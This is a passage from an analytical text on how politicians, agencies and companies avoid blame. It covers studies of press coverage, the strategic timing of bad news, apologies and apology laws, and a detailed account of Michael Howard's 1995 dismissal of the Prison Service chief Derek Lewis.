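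A later study, *Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective*, measured how closely responses follow pressure. Hood, Jennings and Copeland coded 2,036 articles about personal scandals involving four heads of government: Bill Clinton, Tony Blair, Bertie Ahern of Ireland and Jean Chrétien of Canada. Blame was 8.9 points higher on days when the leader's side responded, although the average day scored only about 2. After allowing for earlier blame, they found that responses in general did not reduce blame. Only the leaders' personal statements did, especially those accepting responsibility.

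In the same data, none of the four leaders clearly went through all three stages of retreat in order. Denials typically came after about 10 days and acceptances of responsibility after 31, but this gap partly reflects differences between leaders. Chrétien's side gave 20 of the 21 responses that admitted a problem while denying responsibility, and Clinton's gave 15 of the 22 that accepted responsibility. Ahern's side denied the problem 33 times and accepted responsibility once.

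### Did the exam bodies protect ministers?

Morris, the English education secretary, resigned, while no Scottish minister did. If delegation protects ministers, she should have been safer than they were, because she had both a regulator and separate exam boards to blame. Two cases cannot settle whether it does, particularly as Morris said on leaving that she had not been as effective as she should have been in the job as a whole.

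The Scottish case better shows how loosely press blame follows formal responsibility. The SQA answered to the department for enterprise and lifelong learning, under Henry McLeish. But because the crisis concerned school results, Sam Galbraith, the education minister, "took all the flak", according to Tes' *SQA gets a new master*. McLeish apologised in the second week and became Scotland's first minister that October. He then moved Galbraith to another post.

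Galbraith's successor, Jack McConnell, prompted all 24 members of the SQA's board to offer their resignations. Times Higher Education's *Minister holds fate of board that oversaw SQA fiasco* (2000) reported that he had so far accepted only the chairman's. In December a committee of the Scottish Parliament, which had the power to question everyone, also blamed the board, for failing to monitor the SQA. Newspapers had blamed a minister for months, but the committee decided that ministers were not directly culpable because the SQA had worked in an "information vacuum", as Times Higher Education's *Scots ministers let off hook for results fiasco* (2000) reported.

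### The European Central Bank and the Libyan coast guard

The press study cited earlier for its finding on independent agencies offers better evidence on delegation because it compares coverage of the same policy before and after governments changed who carried it out. The researchers distinguished whether the body taking on a task was independent from whether it was external. An independent body, such as a central bank, is outside the government's control. An external body, such as a foreign authority or a private company, is not part of the government's own institutions.

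They expected an independent agent to shift blame, because an opposition party looks foolish if it attacks ministers for a decision they had no power to make. They also expected an external agent to obscure blame, because journalists and opposition politicians watch their own institutions more closely than foreign or private ones.

The first comparison concerned rescues of indebted eurozone countries. From May 2010, member states relied mainly on rescue funds they controlled themselves. From July 2012, they relied more on the European Central Bank, which announced that it would buy the bonds of struggling countries. The second concerned the Mediterranean, where the EU had used its own border agency, Frontex, but from 2017 increasingly relied on the Libyan coast guard. For the year after each change, the researchers counted statements of blame in the *Guardian* and in two quality newspapers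 each from Germany, France and Austria, finding a total of 424.

| Policy and target of blame | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| **Financial rescues: all statements** | 112 | 89 |
| Member states | 69 (62%) | 30 (34%) |
| European Central Bank | 9 (8%) | 38 (43%) |
| **Border control: all statements** | 164 | 59 |
| Member states | 63 (38%) | 18 (31%) |
| Frontex | 99 (60%) | 23 (39%) |
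| Libya | 2 (1%) | 18 (31%) |

Member states received much less blame in both cases, but for different reasons. If their share had stayed at 62 per cent after the central bank stepped in, they would have received about 55 of the 89 statements instead of 30, so most of the reduction came from blame shifting. In the border case, an unchanged share would have given them about 23 statements, close to the actual 18. Nearly all of that reduction therefore came from the fall in the total, as would be expected from blame obfuscation.

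Politicians helped shift the blame in the first case. Wolfgang Schäuble, Germany's finance minister, warned that the central bank was endangering its independence, and even some opposition politicians attacked the bank instead of the government. After the change in the Mediterranean, governments rarely blamed the Libyans, because few people were blaming the governments and they had little reason to start an argument.

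The border result is the less secure of the two. The first year included most of 2015, when about a million people crossed the Mediterranean to Europe, compared with about 170,000 in 2017. With fewer arrivals, newspapers might have printed less criticism in the second period even if Frontex had stayed in charge. The researchers reply that pressure also eased in the financial crisis without a significant fall in total criticism, but it may not have eased by the same amount. The targets of blame can also change as a crisis goes on. *COVID-19 and figures of blame*, a study of British online news, found that coverage directed blame outwards at first, but the government later became the main target. The EU sample included no newspapers from Greece or Italy, where people felt both policies most.

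If the border result holds, it is more worrying for accountability than the European Central Bank result. The bank's president regularly answers questions in the European Parliament, so the blame moved to someone a parliament could question. European parliaments could not summon a Libyan coast guard commander. They could still question the ministers who paid for the boats and training, but those ministers faced less public pressure to explain themselves. The researchers conclude that governments should not delegate in this way without new accountability arrangements to compensate.

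### Blame games in Britain, Germany and Switzerland

Counts of statements do little to explain why the same failure would end one minister's career but not another's. In *Policy Controversies and Political Blame Games*, Hinterleitner (2020) looks to political institutions for an explanation. The book traces fifteen controversies in Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, using a close reading of press coverage along with official reports and polls.

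Hinterleitner found that Germans fight over policy failures more aggressively than the British do, despite Germany's reputation for consensus and Britain's for fierce debate. German ministers may have to resign over failures they had no personal part in, and opponents can use parliamentary inquiries to uncover damaging facts. British ministers usually resign only when they are personally at fault. They also change posts often, and agencies run many public services on their behalf.

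Swiss opponents can rarely force a member of the government out, so they try to build a majority in parliament to change the policy. *Mapping the Influence of Institutional Factors*, the chapter that compares the three countries, concludes that changing a policy is a much more realistic goal in Switzerland than damaging a politician. In Britain, both goals are difficult to achieve.

The Child Support Agency is a good example of the British pattern. The Conservatives set it up with a complicated formula for calculating payments, and it soon built up a huge backlog. Labour promised radical reform before winning the 1997 election, but its simpler formula depended on a new computer system. In November 2004, after repeated delays, the government admitted that the system did not work. Blair called the agency's failures unacceptable, and its chief executive resigned. Ministers blamed the computer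 supplier and the scheme they had inherited.

The government apologised in 2005 and promised another reform. Early in 2006 it rejected the new chief executive's proposals as too expensive and ordered a further review. After a harsh report from the public auditor that summer, it announced that it would dismantle the agency. Parents had waited nine years since the election, many without the money the absent parent owed them, and no minister had lost office over it.

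Ministers again departed from the staged sequence, admitting the problem from the start and staying at the second stage for years. Hinterleitner attributes their safety to the distance between the ministry and the agency, which led the press and the opposition to treat the affair as an administrative failure. The opposition was also divided. The Liberal Democrats wanted to abolish the agency early on, but the Conservatives had created it and could hardly lead an attack on it. Changes of minister also helped, because each newcomer could ask for time to study the problem. In 2005 alone, the post passed from Alan Johnson to David Blunkett to John Hutton.

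The government's direct involvement in the Millennium Dome, a loss-making national exhibition in London in 2000, drew blame to the responsible minister, Lord Falconer. Blair's government had promoted the Dome as a symbol of its modern politics, so opponents attacked Falconer by name and called for him to resign. He stayed, protected by the British convention on resignations, while the company running the exhibition lost one chief executive and demoted the next.

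Institutions are not the only possible explanation. Three of the four British controversies took place mainly under Labour governments with secure majorities, which could have withstood criticism under many constitutions. British ministers do sometimes lose office over departmental failures. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, gives the example of Amber Rudd, who resigned as home secretary over the Windrush scandal after officials had briefed her poorly. In that scandal, the government had wrongly treated long-settled Caribbean migrants as illegal. Hinterleitner could answer that Rudd had personally given a parliamentary committee wrong information, but if personal fault is defined loosely enough, the convention would fit almost any outcome.

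### Newspapers, voters and failures without a scandal

Heavy criticism in the press does not always mean that voters are angry. Clinton's approval rating peaked during his impeachment, while newspapers were still full of the scandal. The Dome received months of hostile coverage, but most visitors were satisfied and Labour won the next election by a landslide. A costly failure can also receive little coverage. In 2007 Metronet, a private company renovating much of the London Underground, collapsed at great public expense. The *Sun*, then Britain's best-selling daily, published only twelve articles on it in three years, although millions of its readers were paying for the failure through their taxes.

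Coded press coverage matters because officials fear the press whether or not it reflects public opinion. But the coverage also depends on who is free to speak. The Institute for Government notes that British civil servants cannot publicly present their side when ministers blame them. So a coder who counts accusations will find many by ministers against civil servants but few in the other direction, even if the civil servants have the better case.

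Studying only failures that reached the press creates a bias that careful coding cannot remove. Suppose ten ministers each delegate a risky service, all ten services fail, and the public notices only two of the failures. Researchers who study those two may find newspapers attacking the ministers and conclude that delegation gave no protection. But delegation may have protected the other eight ministers by keeping their failures out of the papers.

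## Release dates and apologies

Officials can also keep bad news out of the papers by choosing the day they release it. Jo Moore, an adviser to the British transport secretary Stephen Byers, proposed this in an email on 11 September 2001 about news to "bury". She was at home watching the attacks on television, and sent the email at 2.55 pm London time, less than an hour after the second plane hit the World Trade Center. She had in mind a minor but unpopular increase in the expenses paid to local councillors, which the ministry had to announce anyway.

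Moore addressed the email to Alun Evans, the ministry's director of communications. In *'A good day to bury bad news'*, Evans (2021) recalls that he was away from his desk and that his assistant forwarded it to several press officers. The ministry released its proposal on expenses the next day, according to PR Watch's *British PR Adviser Used Attacks To Bury Story*. Nobody outside noticed for four weeks. Evans believes that the forwarding made the leak possible, while according to Martin Stanley's *Jo Moore and Martin Sixsmith*, someone read the email aloud at an event and a guest from outside the civil service passed it on. Evans also explains that Moore wrote down something so damaging because she liked to have a record that she could cite later if colleagues ignored her wishes.

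Byers reprimanded Moore but kept her on, with the support of Tony Blair, the prime minister. The Independent reported that Sir Richard Mottram, the ministry's most senior civil servant, had told Byers that civil service rules did not allow her dismissal. Mottram later disputed on BBC News that the decision to keep her had been his. A committee of MPs found confusion over who was ultimately responsible for employing her, according to BBC News' *'Catastrophic feud' over terror e-mail* (2002). She was formally a civil servant under Mottram's discipline, but in practice the minister she was trying to help protected her.

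In February 2002 colleagues accused Moore of planning to bury more news on the day of Princess Margaret's funeral. She resigned, and Byers announced that Evans's successor, Martin Sixsmith, had resigned too, which Sixsmith denied. Byers left in May, and the government broke up the ministry. The story about councillors' expenses would almost certainly have done less damage.

### Separating design from coincidence

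Moore's email proves intent in one case, and it is known only because it leaked. To find out whether governments regularly time unpopular actions this way, researchers have to compare the dates of many decisions with the news at the time.

In *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015) studied whether Israel timed military operations against Palestinians to avoid American television news. They used daily records of attacks by both sides from 2000 to 2011 and measured "news pressure", the airtime that evening newscasts on ABC, CBS and NBC gave to their top three stories unrelated to the conflict. These newscasts last 30 minutes, so longer top stories leave less time for other news.

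Israel carried out attacks on 53.2 per cent of the days just before major American political and sports events, compared with 38.7 per cent of other days, according to Zhuravskaya (2017), in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines*. The daily number of victims was about 1.5 times as high. Most of that increase seems to come from attacks occurring on a larger share of days, since 53.2 is 1.37 times 38.7.

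Several checks make coincidence an unlikely explanation. The timing of the attacks matched only events that planners could foresee, such as an inauguration or a sports final, and not surprises such as earthquakes. Targeted killings, which the army carries out whenever it finds the target, showed no such pattern, and neither did attacks with light weapons, which are less likely to kill civilians. The timing of Palestinian attacks, which many separate groups carried out, did not match American news either.

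The timing of Israeli attacks was linked to other American news on the following day, even though American networks were 20 to 30 per cent more likely to cover an attack on the day it happened. Durante and Zhuravskaya explain this by the content of the coverage. Reports on both days gave the number of victims, but those on the second day more often included funerals and interviews with relatives. An election or inauguration might also affect Israeli planning for diplomatic reasons, but the list of events included sports, which are less likely to do so. The study did not test whether Americans blamed Israel less as a result of the timing.

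Djourelova and Durante (2019), in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, applied the same method to elected politicians. American presidents can sign executive orders, which direct the government without a vote in Congress, on any day. Between 1979 and 2016, presidents signed at least one order on about 10 per cent of days. When the top three stories on the next day's news ran five minutes longer, the probability of a president signing an order rose by 2.3 percentage points, or nearly a quarter.

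The timing of presidents' orders matched big news events only when the opposing party controlled Congress and was likely to criticise the president. This happened with orders on subjects that the president and Congress had recently disagreed about, but not with routine ones. The timing matched predictable news, not surprises such as mass shootings. A busy official calendar might put signings and big events in the same week, but it would not easily explain why the pattern depended on who controlled Congress.

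Timing affected coverage, since television gave a new order about 75 per cent less time when the leading stories ran five minutes longer. Under a hostile Congress, coverage of orders was associated with a rise of 0.7 percentage points in the share of people who disapproved of the president. But only about 1.4 per cent of orders appeared on the evening news, so the expected rise in disapproval from an average order was about a hundredth of a point. Presidents therefore have a reason to choose the date only for the few contentious orders that would attract attention. Timing weakens public pressure more than formal accountability, because Congress and the courts can read every order whenever the president signs it.

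Politicians can also create the distraction themselves. *Distracting from the Epstein files?* (2025) compares Donald Trump's social media posts with media coverage of the files on Jeffrey Epstein, the late sex offender. After Fox News covered the files more, the language of Trump's posts became more unusual. Coverage on CNN and MSNBC had no detectable effect, which suggests that Trump was responding to a threat among his own supporters. The study did not examine whether the posts drew media coverage away from the files.

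### Bad news on Fridays

David Gergen, an aide to Ronald Reagan, advised releasing unwelcome news at four o'clock on a Friday afternoon. Companies seem to have followed similar advice. In an early version of their study, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, Stefano DellaVigna and Joshua Pollet found that quarterly earnings announced on a Friday were 45 per cent more likely than those announced on other days to fall short of analysts' expectations. In the published version, *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (2009), they found that share prices reacted 15 per cent less at first to Friday announcements and 70 per cent more later, as one would expect if investors paid less attention on Fridays.

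But companies that announce on Fridays may differ from the rest. Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday Announcements Special?*, describes testing this with Roni Michaely and Amir Rubin. They compared Monday-to-Thursday announcements by companies that had ever announced on a Friday with those by companies that never had. Investors reacted less to the first group on those days too. Within that group, they reacted to Friday announcements the same way as to any others. Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, report that after correcting for this difference, the weaker Friday reaction in America remains for earnings but not for other news. They found no Friday inattention in Australia, where companies must disclose important news continuously.

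Ed deHaan and colleagues measured attention more directly, using press articles, downloads of company filings, Google searches and how quickly analysts updated their forecasts. Simmons (2014), in *Ed deHaan*, reports their results for more than 120,000 earnings announcements from 2000 to 2011. Attention fell after trading hours and on days when many companies reported, but it was no lower on Fridays. Companies released worse news at all three times, so they seem to have been wrong to expect less attention on Fridays but right about the other two.

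Companies often change their announcement dates for innocent reasons, which makes a deliberate change hard to spot. DeHaan also points out that moving an announcement is easy, so a manager may try it even if it will probably fail. It can still backfire when investors know the trick. Scheduling an earnings announcement for a Friday lowers a company's share price before the company releases the figures.

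Avoiding blame may not be the only motive for timing bad news. *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko, 2016) found that companies released their worst earnings news on Friday evenings, and that insiders then traded in the direction of the news. A manager who sells shares before other investors have absorbed a bad report profits from the delay.

### Drug safety alerts

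Poor timing can lead to injuries when the bad news is a safety warning. Luis Diestre and colleagues studied 441 safety alerts that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, issued from 1999 to 2016, more of them on Fridays than on any other day. *The Friday Effect* found that people shared Friday alerts 34 per cent less on social media and that 23 to 66 per cent fewer news articles mentioned them. It estimates that moving a Friday alert to another weekday would reduce the drug's side effects by 9 to 12 per cent and deaths by 22 to 36 per cent.

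These estimates cover the six months after an alert and come from an FDA database that includes unverified reports. The difference between Fridays and other days shrank over those months, which fits the idea that doctors heard about Friday alerts later. Diestre argues that the FDA would do better to hold a Friday alert until the following week. *Are Friday Drug Safety Alerts Deadly?* (2022) reports the FDA's reply that it cannot hold back critical safety information.

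The evidence of intent is much weaker for FDA alerts than for executive orders. Companies that had lobbied the FDA were 49 to 56 per cent more likely to have their alerts come out on a Friday. That is suspicious, but companies that lobby may also sell different drugs or deal more with the regulator. The researchers said they could not tell whether the companies or the FDA knew about the Friday effect.

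Ordinary deadlines can produce a similar pattern. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li found that approvals of new drugs surge at the end of the month, before major holidays and especially in December, which accounts for about 20 per cent of them. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) reports that drugs approved in these surges later caused more hospitalisations and deaths. Companies want people to notice approvals, so the surges cannot be an attempt to hide them. The researchers attribute the pattern to reviews rushed to meet internal deadlines. Officials might likewise send out safety alerts on Fridays to finish work before the weekend, although this would not explain the difference between companies that lobby and those that do not.

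Organisations can also release bad news late, as when an AI developer publishes a model's safety report weeks after releasing the model. Delay is hard to prove because outsiders rarely know when managers learned of a problem. *Short Termism Bad News Disclosure and Public Health* instead uses the FDA's public reports of side effects, which show when a manager could have known. Companies under pressure to deliver short-term results recalled drugs later than other companies did, even when both sold the same drug.

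### Apologies and non-apologies

In a full apology, the speaker says what they did, accepts that it was wrong, acknowledges the harm, and offers to repair it or accept a consequence. A non-apology sounds like an apology but leaves out the admission of fault. The table shows three common forms of non-apology, using the invented example of the gas depot fire that killed eleven people.

| Form | What the head of the licensing agency might say | What is missing |
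|---|---|---|
| Conditional | "I am sorry if residents felt unsafe." | An admission that anyone came to harm |
| Passive | "Mistakes were made during licensing." | Who made them |
| Regret without fault | "We deeply regret the loss of eleven lives." | Responsibility for the deaths |
| Full apology | "I licensed the depot without a safety valve. That was wrong, and eleven people died. Every depot will have one by March." | – |

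In May 2002 the ministry and Sixsmith used the passive voice in an agreed statement on the Moore affair, which referred to "these unfortunate events, for which no blame is being apportioned". Tony Wright, who chaired the committee of MPs, told the House of Commons that this meant "No one is responsible for anything", according to Hansard (2003), the official record of debates.

Moore's own apology in October 2001 was better than that. According to The Independent's *'Soft-focus' apology from embattled spin doctor fails to placate critics*, she apologised on television for "the huge offence I have caused by sending the e-mail". The sentence has no "if" and names both the person and the act. She called the email a "terrible error of judgment" and said she understood people's disgust.

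Moore apologised for causing offence, which people felt only because the email leaked. She did not mention the attempt to hide an announcement from the public, or that the ministry had released it the next day. She hoped everyone would accept that "we all do things we regret in life", which presents her fault as one that everybody shares. Theresa May, for the opposition, objected that Moore had apologised to Byers and not to the victims' families. Moore kept her job and thanked the government for another chance, so she suffered little beyond embarrassment. Blair's spokesman then said that the government regretted the offence to the families, but he admitted no fault and said it was "time to draw a line and move on".

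### What the words do

Experiments can test whether such differences in wording matter. In an early one, Kathleen McGraw's *Avoiding Blame* (1990), participants judged a politician who had made an unpopular decision and then explained it in one of several ways. Justifications generally helped the politician more than excuses did. An excuse may reduce blame for the decision but make the politician look weak. That would fit Miller and Reeves's finding that leaders benefit from accepting blame, which held in both simplified invented stories and examples from real crises.

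Expressing sympathy without taking responsibility may be worse than not apologising at all. In a 2003 experiment by Jennifer Robbennolt, a legal scholar, participants imagined that a cyclist had injured them and then offered a settlement. If the cyclist took responsibility, 73 per cent were inclined to accept, compared with 52 per cent if the cyclist did not apologise and 35 per cent if the cyclist expressed only sympathy.

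Garofalo and Rott tested regret in a version of the Zurich game with 868 participants in Spain. The decision-maker had to choose the split but could delegate announcing it. Whoever announced an unfair split had to pick one of two prepared messages. One expressed emotional regret, and the other cited a rational need for the money and added that the receivers would have done the same. Each receiver could then pay €1 to take up to €3.50 from the decision-maker and from the spokesperson. In half the versions, receivers had to take the same amount from both, so neither could shift blame to the other.

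| Message announcing the unfair split | Receivers who punished when they could treat the two differently | Receivers who punished when they had to treat both the same |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional regret | 70% | 55% |
| Rational need | 44% | 52% |

Receivers punished regretful messages more only when blame could shift between the decision-maker and the spokesperson. Garofalo and Rott conclude that receivers saw the regret as a way of dodging responsibility. Spokespeople chose the regretful message much more often than decision-makers did, which explains why their announcements had attracted more punishment overall. When both used the same message, there was no detectable difference in how much they were punished.

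These conclusions depend on small groups. Only eight receivers heard regret from a decision-maker whom they could punish separately. Among decision-makers alone or spokespeople alone, the difference between the messages could be due to chance. Both players kept their €9 while expressing regret, so the experiment provides little evidence about apologies that come with an offer of repair.

### Apology laws

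In a lawsuit, an apology can serve as evidence of fault. Many US states have passed laws to remove this risk, mostly for doctors. Massachusetts passed the first in 1986, after a driver who had killed a state senator's daughter never apologised, reportedly for fear of the legal consequences. Most of these laws keep only expressions of sympathy out of evidence, so a doctor can safely say "I am sorry for your loss", but "I gave you the wrong dose" may still come up in court. In Robbennolt's experiment, the kind of statement these laws protect did worse than silence. A few states, including Colorado, also protect admissions of fault.

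Studies of malpractice claims disagree about the effect of apology laws. Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu, in *Does Sorry Work?* (2011), found that the laws led to quicker settlements and to smaller payments for severe injuries. Their data came from a national database that records only claims that ended in a payment, so it left out lawsuits that patients lost or dropped. Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi, in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), used fuller records from an insurer that covered 90 per cent of the doctors in one specialty. They report that apology laws made lawsuits more likely and payments larger for doctors who did not regularly operate, and made no substantial difference for surgeons. They suggest that an apology can alert patients to an error, and that patients can then look for other evidence even though they cannot quote the apology in court. Patients are more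 likely to notice a surgical error without being told.

The insurer's data are the better evidence on whether the laws reduce lawsuits, and they suggest that the laws do not. But the data measure the effect of a law, not of a good apology. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors, apologising and offering compensation. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new lawsuits there then fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison group, and claims may have been falling elsewhere in the state, so the programme may have caused only part of the drop.

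### Why leaders still deflect blame

Deflecting blame may serve a leader's interests even if accepting it wins more support in experiments, because Miller and Reeves's respondents already knew about the crisis. A leader deciding what to say may still hope that the story will fade or that nobody will trace the failure to the leader's office. Suppose that accepting blame loses a leader 40 points of support, and that deflecting it loses 60 if it fails and none if it works. Deflecting then loses less support on average if it has more than a one in three chance of working, since two thirds of 60 is 40. The experiments compare the loss from accepting blame with the loss from failing to deflect it, but they do not measure the chance that deflecting works. That chance may often be good, because most executive orders never reach the evening news, and Moore's colleagues released their announcement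 without anyone noticing why.

A leader may also deflect first because a confession can be made later but not taken back. This would help explain why ministers in the exam controversies accepted full responsibility only after trying most of the alternatives. Waiting makes the eventual apology less convincing, but a leader who expects public attention to fade may accept that risk.

It also matters whom the speaker answers to. Miller and Reeves studied elected executives, who answer mainly to voters. A prime minister can dismiss a minister, and patients can sue a hospital, so words that raise public support for a minister or hospital can also serve as evidence of fault.

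Some leaders probably just misjudge the public, as the executives who released bad earnings on Fridays seem to have misjudged investors. After the market closed on a Friday in March 2012, the online discount company Groupon announced that its losses were larger than it had reported. Its shares fell 9 per cent within an hour.

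## A case in detail: the dismissal of the Prison Service chief in 1995

Michael Howard, Britain's home secretary from 1993 to 1997, blamed two prison escapes on the agency that ran the prisons, and in October 1995 he dismissed its head, Derek Lewis. Howard kept his post, but Lewis sued him. Records that emerged over the next two years show how far a minister could control a decision while telling Parliament that an agency had made it.

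### Ministers and executive agencies

By convention, British ministers answer to Parliament for everything their departments do. In 1988 Margaret Thatcher's government began moving public services into executive agencies. An agency remains part of its department but has its own chief executive and targets. Thatcher promised "no change in the arrangements for accountability", as a Labour MP recalled in a 1995 debate (Hansard, *House Of Commons*, 1995). Each agency would answer to a minister, who would answer to Parliament.

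The Prison Service of England and Wales became an agency in April 1993. Lewis, a former television executive, ran it as director general on £125,000 a year. A framework document made him responsible for day-to-day management, in which the home secretary would "not normally become involved". But it entitled the home secretary to be consulted on operational matters that could cause grave public or parliamentary concern. This arrangement was a form of delegation, one of Hood's agency strategies, but it made an exception for the decisions most likely to attract blame.

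### Two escapes and a dismissal

In September 1994 six of the country's most dangerous prisoners, including members of the IRA, escaped from Whitemoor prison. Sir John Woodcock, who led the inquiry, reported in December that people throughout the service were unsure what counted as policy and what as operations, "leading to confusion as to where responsibility lies".

Two weeks later, on 3 January 1995, three prisoners used a copied key to get out of the gym at Parkhurst prison on the Isle of Wight. They collected a ladder from a workshop, cut through a fence and climbed the outer wall. The police caught them five days later. On 10 January, Howard told the House of Commons that he was accountable to Parliament for the whole Prison Service and responsible for its policy, and that an internal inquiry had not traced the escape to any policy decision of his. He added that Parkhurst's governor,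 John Marriott, was "today being removed from his duties" (Hansard, 1995).

General Sir John Learmont, a former army quartermaster general, then spent nine months investigating prison security. His report, as quoted in *Howard fires prison chief over debacle* (Mills, 1995), condemned "a chapter of errors at every level and a naivety that defies belief". On 15 October Howard gave Lewis six hours to resign and later extended the deadline, but Lewis refused. In a letter published as *Your objectives were achieved*, Lewis (1995) told Howard that the service had met every target he had set for it the previous year. On 16 October Howard published the Learmont report and told the Commons that Lewis had ceased to hold his post that day.

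Lewis issued a writ two days later. *Howard was warned not to sack Lewis* (Macintrye and Mills, 1995) reports that it listed 12 alleged incidents of ministerial interference. On 19 October the Labour opposition asked the Commons to condemn Howard for refusing to accept responsibility for the service's failures, and lost by 280 votes to 231.

The Home Office settled with Lewis in 1996 for £220,000 and his legal costs. The Conservative Party told its MPs that the settlement was not an admission of wrongful dismissal. But the government's lawyer had written that Lewis's employment ended "otherwise than in accordance with the terms of his contract", and had offered compensation on the same basis as damages for wrongful dismissal.

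### "No policy decision of mine"

On 16 October, Howard defended himself by saying that Learmont had "not found that any policy decision of mine, directly or indirectly, caused the escape" (Hansard, 1995). Jack Straw, Labour's home affairs spokesman, replied that he could find no such statement in the report. Howard cited the report's covering letter, in which Learmont said he had sent formal warnings to the people he might criticise, up to the level of the Prisons Board. Howard did not sit on the board, so he concluded that the criticism stopped below him.

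The letter showed whom Learmont had criticised, but not that he had examined Howard's policies and cleared them. In his report, Learmont also wrote that the director general needed "minimum political involvement in the day-to-day operation of the Service", and he called for a study of the agency's relationship with the Home Office.

Learmont's report was also not wholly independent of Howard. Ann Widdecombe, who was prisons minister when Howard dismissed Lewis, later told the Commons that a draft had advised against "closed" visits, which keep prisoners physically separated from their visitors. Howard wrote to Learmont that he had decided to introduce closed visits in Whitemoor's special unit, and the final report recommended them. Howard then told MPs that this recommendation "coincides with" his policy. But Learmont contradicted Howard on other matters, such as televisions in cells and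 home leave.

Howard argued more broadly that being accountable for the prisons did not make him responsible for their operational failures. In Bovens's terms, Howard accepted the duty to explain and answer questions about everything, but the consequences only for policy. Lewis faced the consequences for operations, although he could not speak in the Commons.

Straw called the line between policy and operations "wholly artificial" and argued that people can judge a policy only by how it works in practice. Judge Stephen Tumim, the chief inspector of prisons, said that dividing the two meant the home secretary was "not responsible for anything at all".

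A rule about handcuffs supports their objection. In April 1995 the Prison Service began handcuffing women whenever it escorted them outside prison. When an MP wrote to Howard to complain about how the service restrained women, a Prison Service director replied. Howard told the Commons that the service had not consulted him about the change, which it had made because women under escort were escaping at twice the rate of men. That may have been a good reason, but a rule for every woman prisoner in England and Wales is a policy in any ordinary sense.

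### The removal of Parkhurst's governor

Howard and Lewis agreed that Lewis had decided to move Marriott out of Parkhurst. They disagreed about whether Howard had pressed Lewis to suspend Marriott, which would have looked more like a punishment, and about who had insisted that he leave on 10 January. Under the service's rules, both decisions belonged to the director general.

During the October debate, Howard released the official minutes of his meeting with Lewis on 10 January. According to the minutes, Howard "wondered" whether suspension would be better and warned that people would see a transfer as "a fudge". He told MPs that he had been entitled to give his view and that Lewis had made the decision.

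Lewis's earlier evidence supported Howard. On 18 January he had told a parliamentary committee that Marriott had to be replaced as governor immediately for operational reasons. When an MP asked whether Howard had told Lewis to get Marriott off the premises that afternoon, Lewis said no. Straw pointed out that Cabinet Office guidance required agency heads to give evidence on their minister's behalf. But the same guidance required them to be accurate, and Lewis had also said on television that the decision to remove Marriott was his own.

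The records that emerged in 1997 are much less favourable to Howard. Widdecombe described the department's papers in a Commons speech, recorded in Hansard's *home affairs*. The Irish Times' *Angry Widdecombe hastens Howard's end* quotes a typed version of the private secretary's notes.

| Question | Howard's answer in October 1995 | Evidence from 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Did he tell Lewis that Marriott should be suspended immediately? | "Untrue" | Widdecombe said the papers proved that he had. Howard himself said he had given Lewis his opinion "in strong language". |
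| Did he consider overruling Lewis? | "There was no question of overruling the director general" | He asked officials and lawyers whether he could, and they said no. |
| Why did Lewis leave the meeting for a time? | He had no idea "at this distance in time" | The day before the debate, he had received an account saying that Lewis went out to think the decision through. |
| Did he insist that Marriott leave that day? | "I did not" | When Lewis suggested "Or tomorrow", Howard replied "No, no, no". |

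Lewis refused to suspend Marriott, so Howard could truthfully say that the director general had made that decision. But the wording of Howard's statement to the Commons determined when Marriott left. Lewis had sent his operational director, Philippa Drew, to Parkhurst to arrange Marriott's departure within a few days. Once she received the text of the statement, she had to remove him that afternoon. Howard had therefore settled an operational question without giving Lewis a formal order.

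Howard might have defended this openly. Sir Peter Lloyd, a former Conservative prisons minister, told the Commons that it would have been "perfectly proper" for Howard to overrule Lewis on something so important, although the lawyers had advised that he could not. Widdecombe also thought that Marriott should have been suspended, but argued that Howard could not admit to pressing for it because he "had dug a hole for himself over policy and operations". If he had admitted making one operational decision, MPs could have asked what others he had made.

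### The missing ground sensors

When the prisoners escaped, Parkhurst's inner fence had no working geophones, which are sensors that detect vibration. According to a letter from Lewis in Hansard (1995) for 2 March, the prison's managers had raised the issue in 1987, and Marriott asked for the sensors several times after becoming governor in 1990. In January 1995 Howard told the Commons that the service had delayed them because building work would have made them much less effective. According to Straw, Learmont found that the sensors could have worked during the building work and would have prevented the escape.

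Howard said that he could not recall hearing about the sensors before the escape. He also argued that ministers should set the prison budget and let the service decide how to spend it. This argument is the strongest part of his defence, because a home secretary who chose the alarms for more than 130 prisons would leave the director general little to manage and would probably make worse choices than the service.

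But ministers' policies also affect what the service can afford. Howard had told a parliamentary committee that the service had not taken money from construction projects, including the sensors, to pay for new cell blocks. Widdecombe said that civil servants later told him his statement was wrong, and that he never corrected it. Howard replied that Lewis had told him the mistake made no practical difference, because the service had found money for the sensors elsewhere. If moving the money did cause any delay, the need for more cells contributed to it, and that need depends partly on the government's sentencing policy.

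Most of the delay, however, predated both Howard and the agency, as did the 1990 decision to keep high-risk prisoners at Parkhurst during the rebuilding without extra security. The internal inquiry called that decision mistaken. The Home Office ran the prisons directly at that time, but by 1995 the ministers who might have answered for the decision had left their posts.

### A thousand documents in 83 days

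The Learmont report counted the papers that the Prison Service sent to ministers over 83 working days between October 1994 and January 1995. There were 1,000 documents, about 12 a day. They included 137 full submissions (formal papers advising ministers), about five every three days. Straw presented the figures as proof of daily interference.

Howard replied that he had to be "properly and fully informed" to answer to Parliament, and that ministers who did not ask for information would neglect their duty. This is a good answer to the charge that the numbers alone prove interference, because a minister can ask for the facts about a riot and still leave the director general free to decide how to deal with it.

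Straw asked how many of the submissions ministers had requested, and how many concerned operations. Another Labour MP asked for a list of all 137, but Widdecombe, who was still defending Howard in public, refused because advice to ministers was confidential (Hansard, 26 October 1995). MPs therefore knew how many submissions there were, but could not tell whether ministers had been asking questions or giving instructions.

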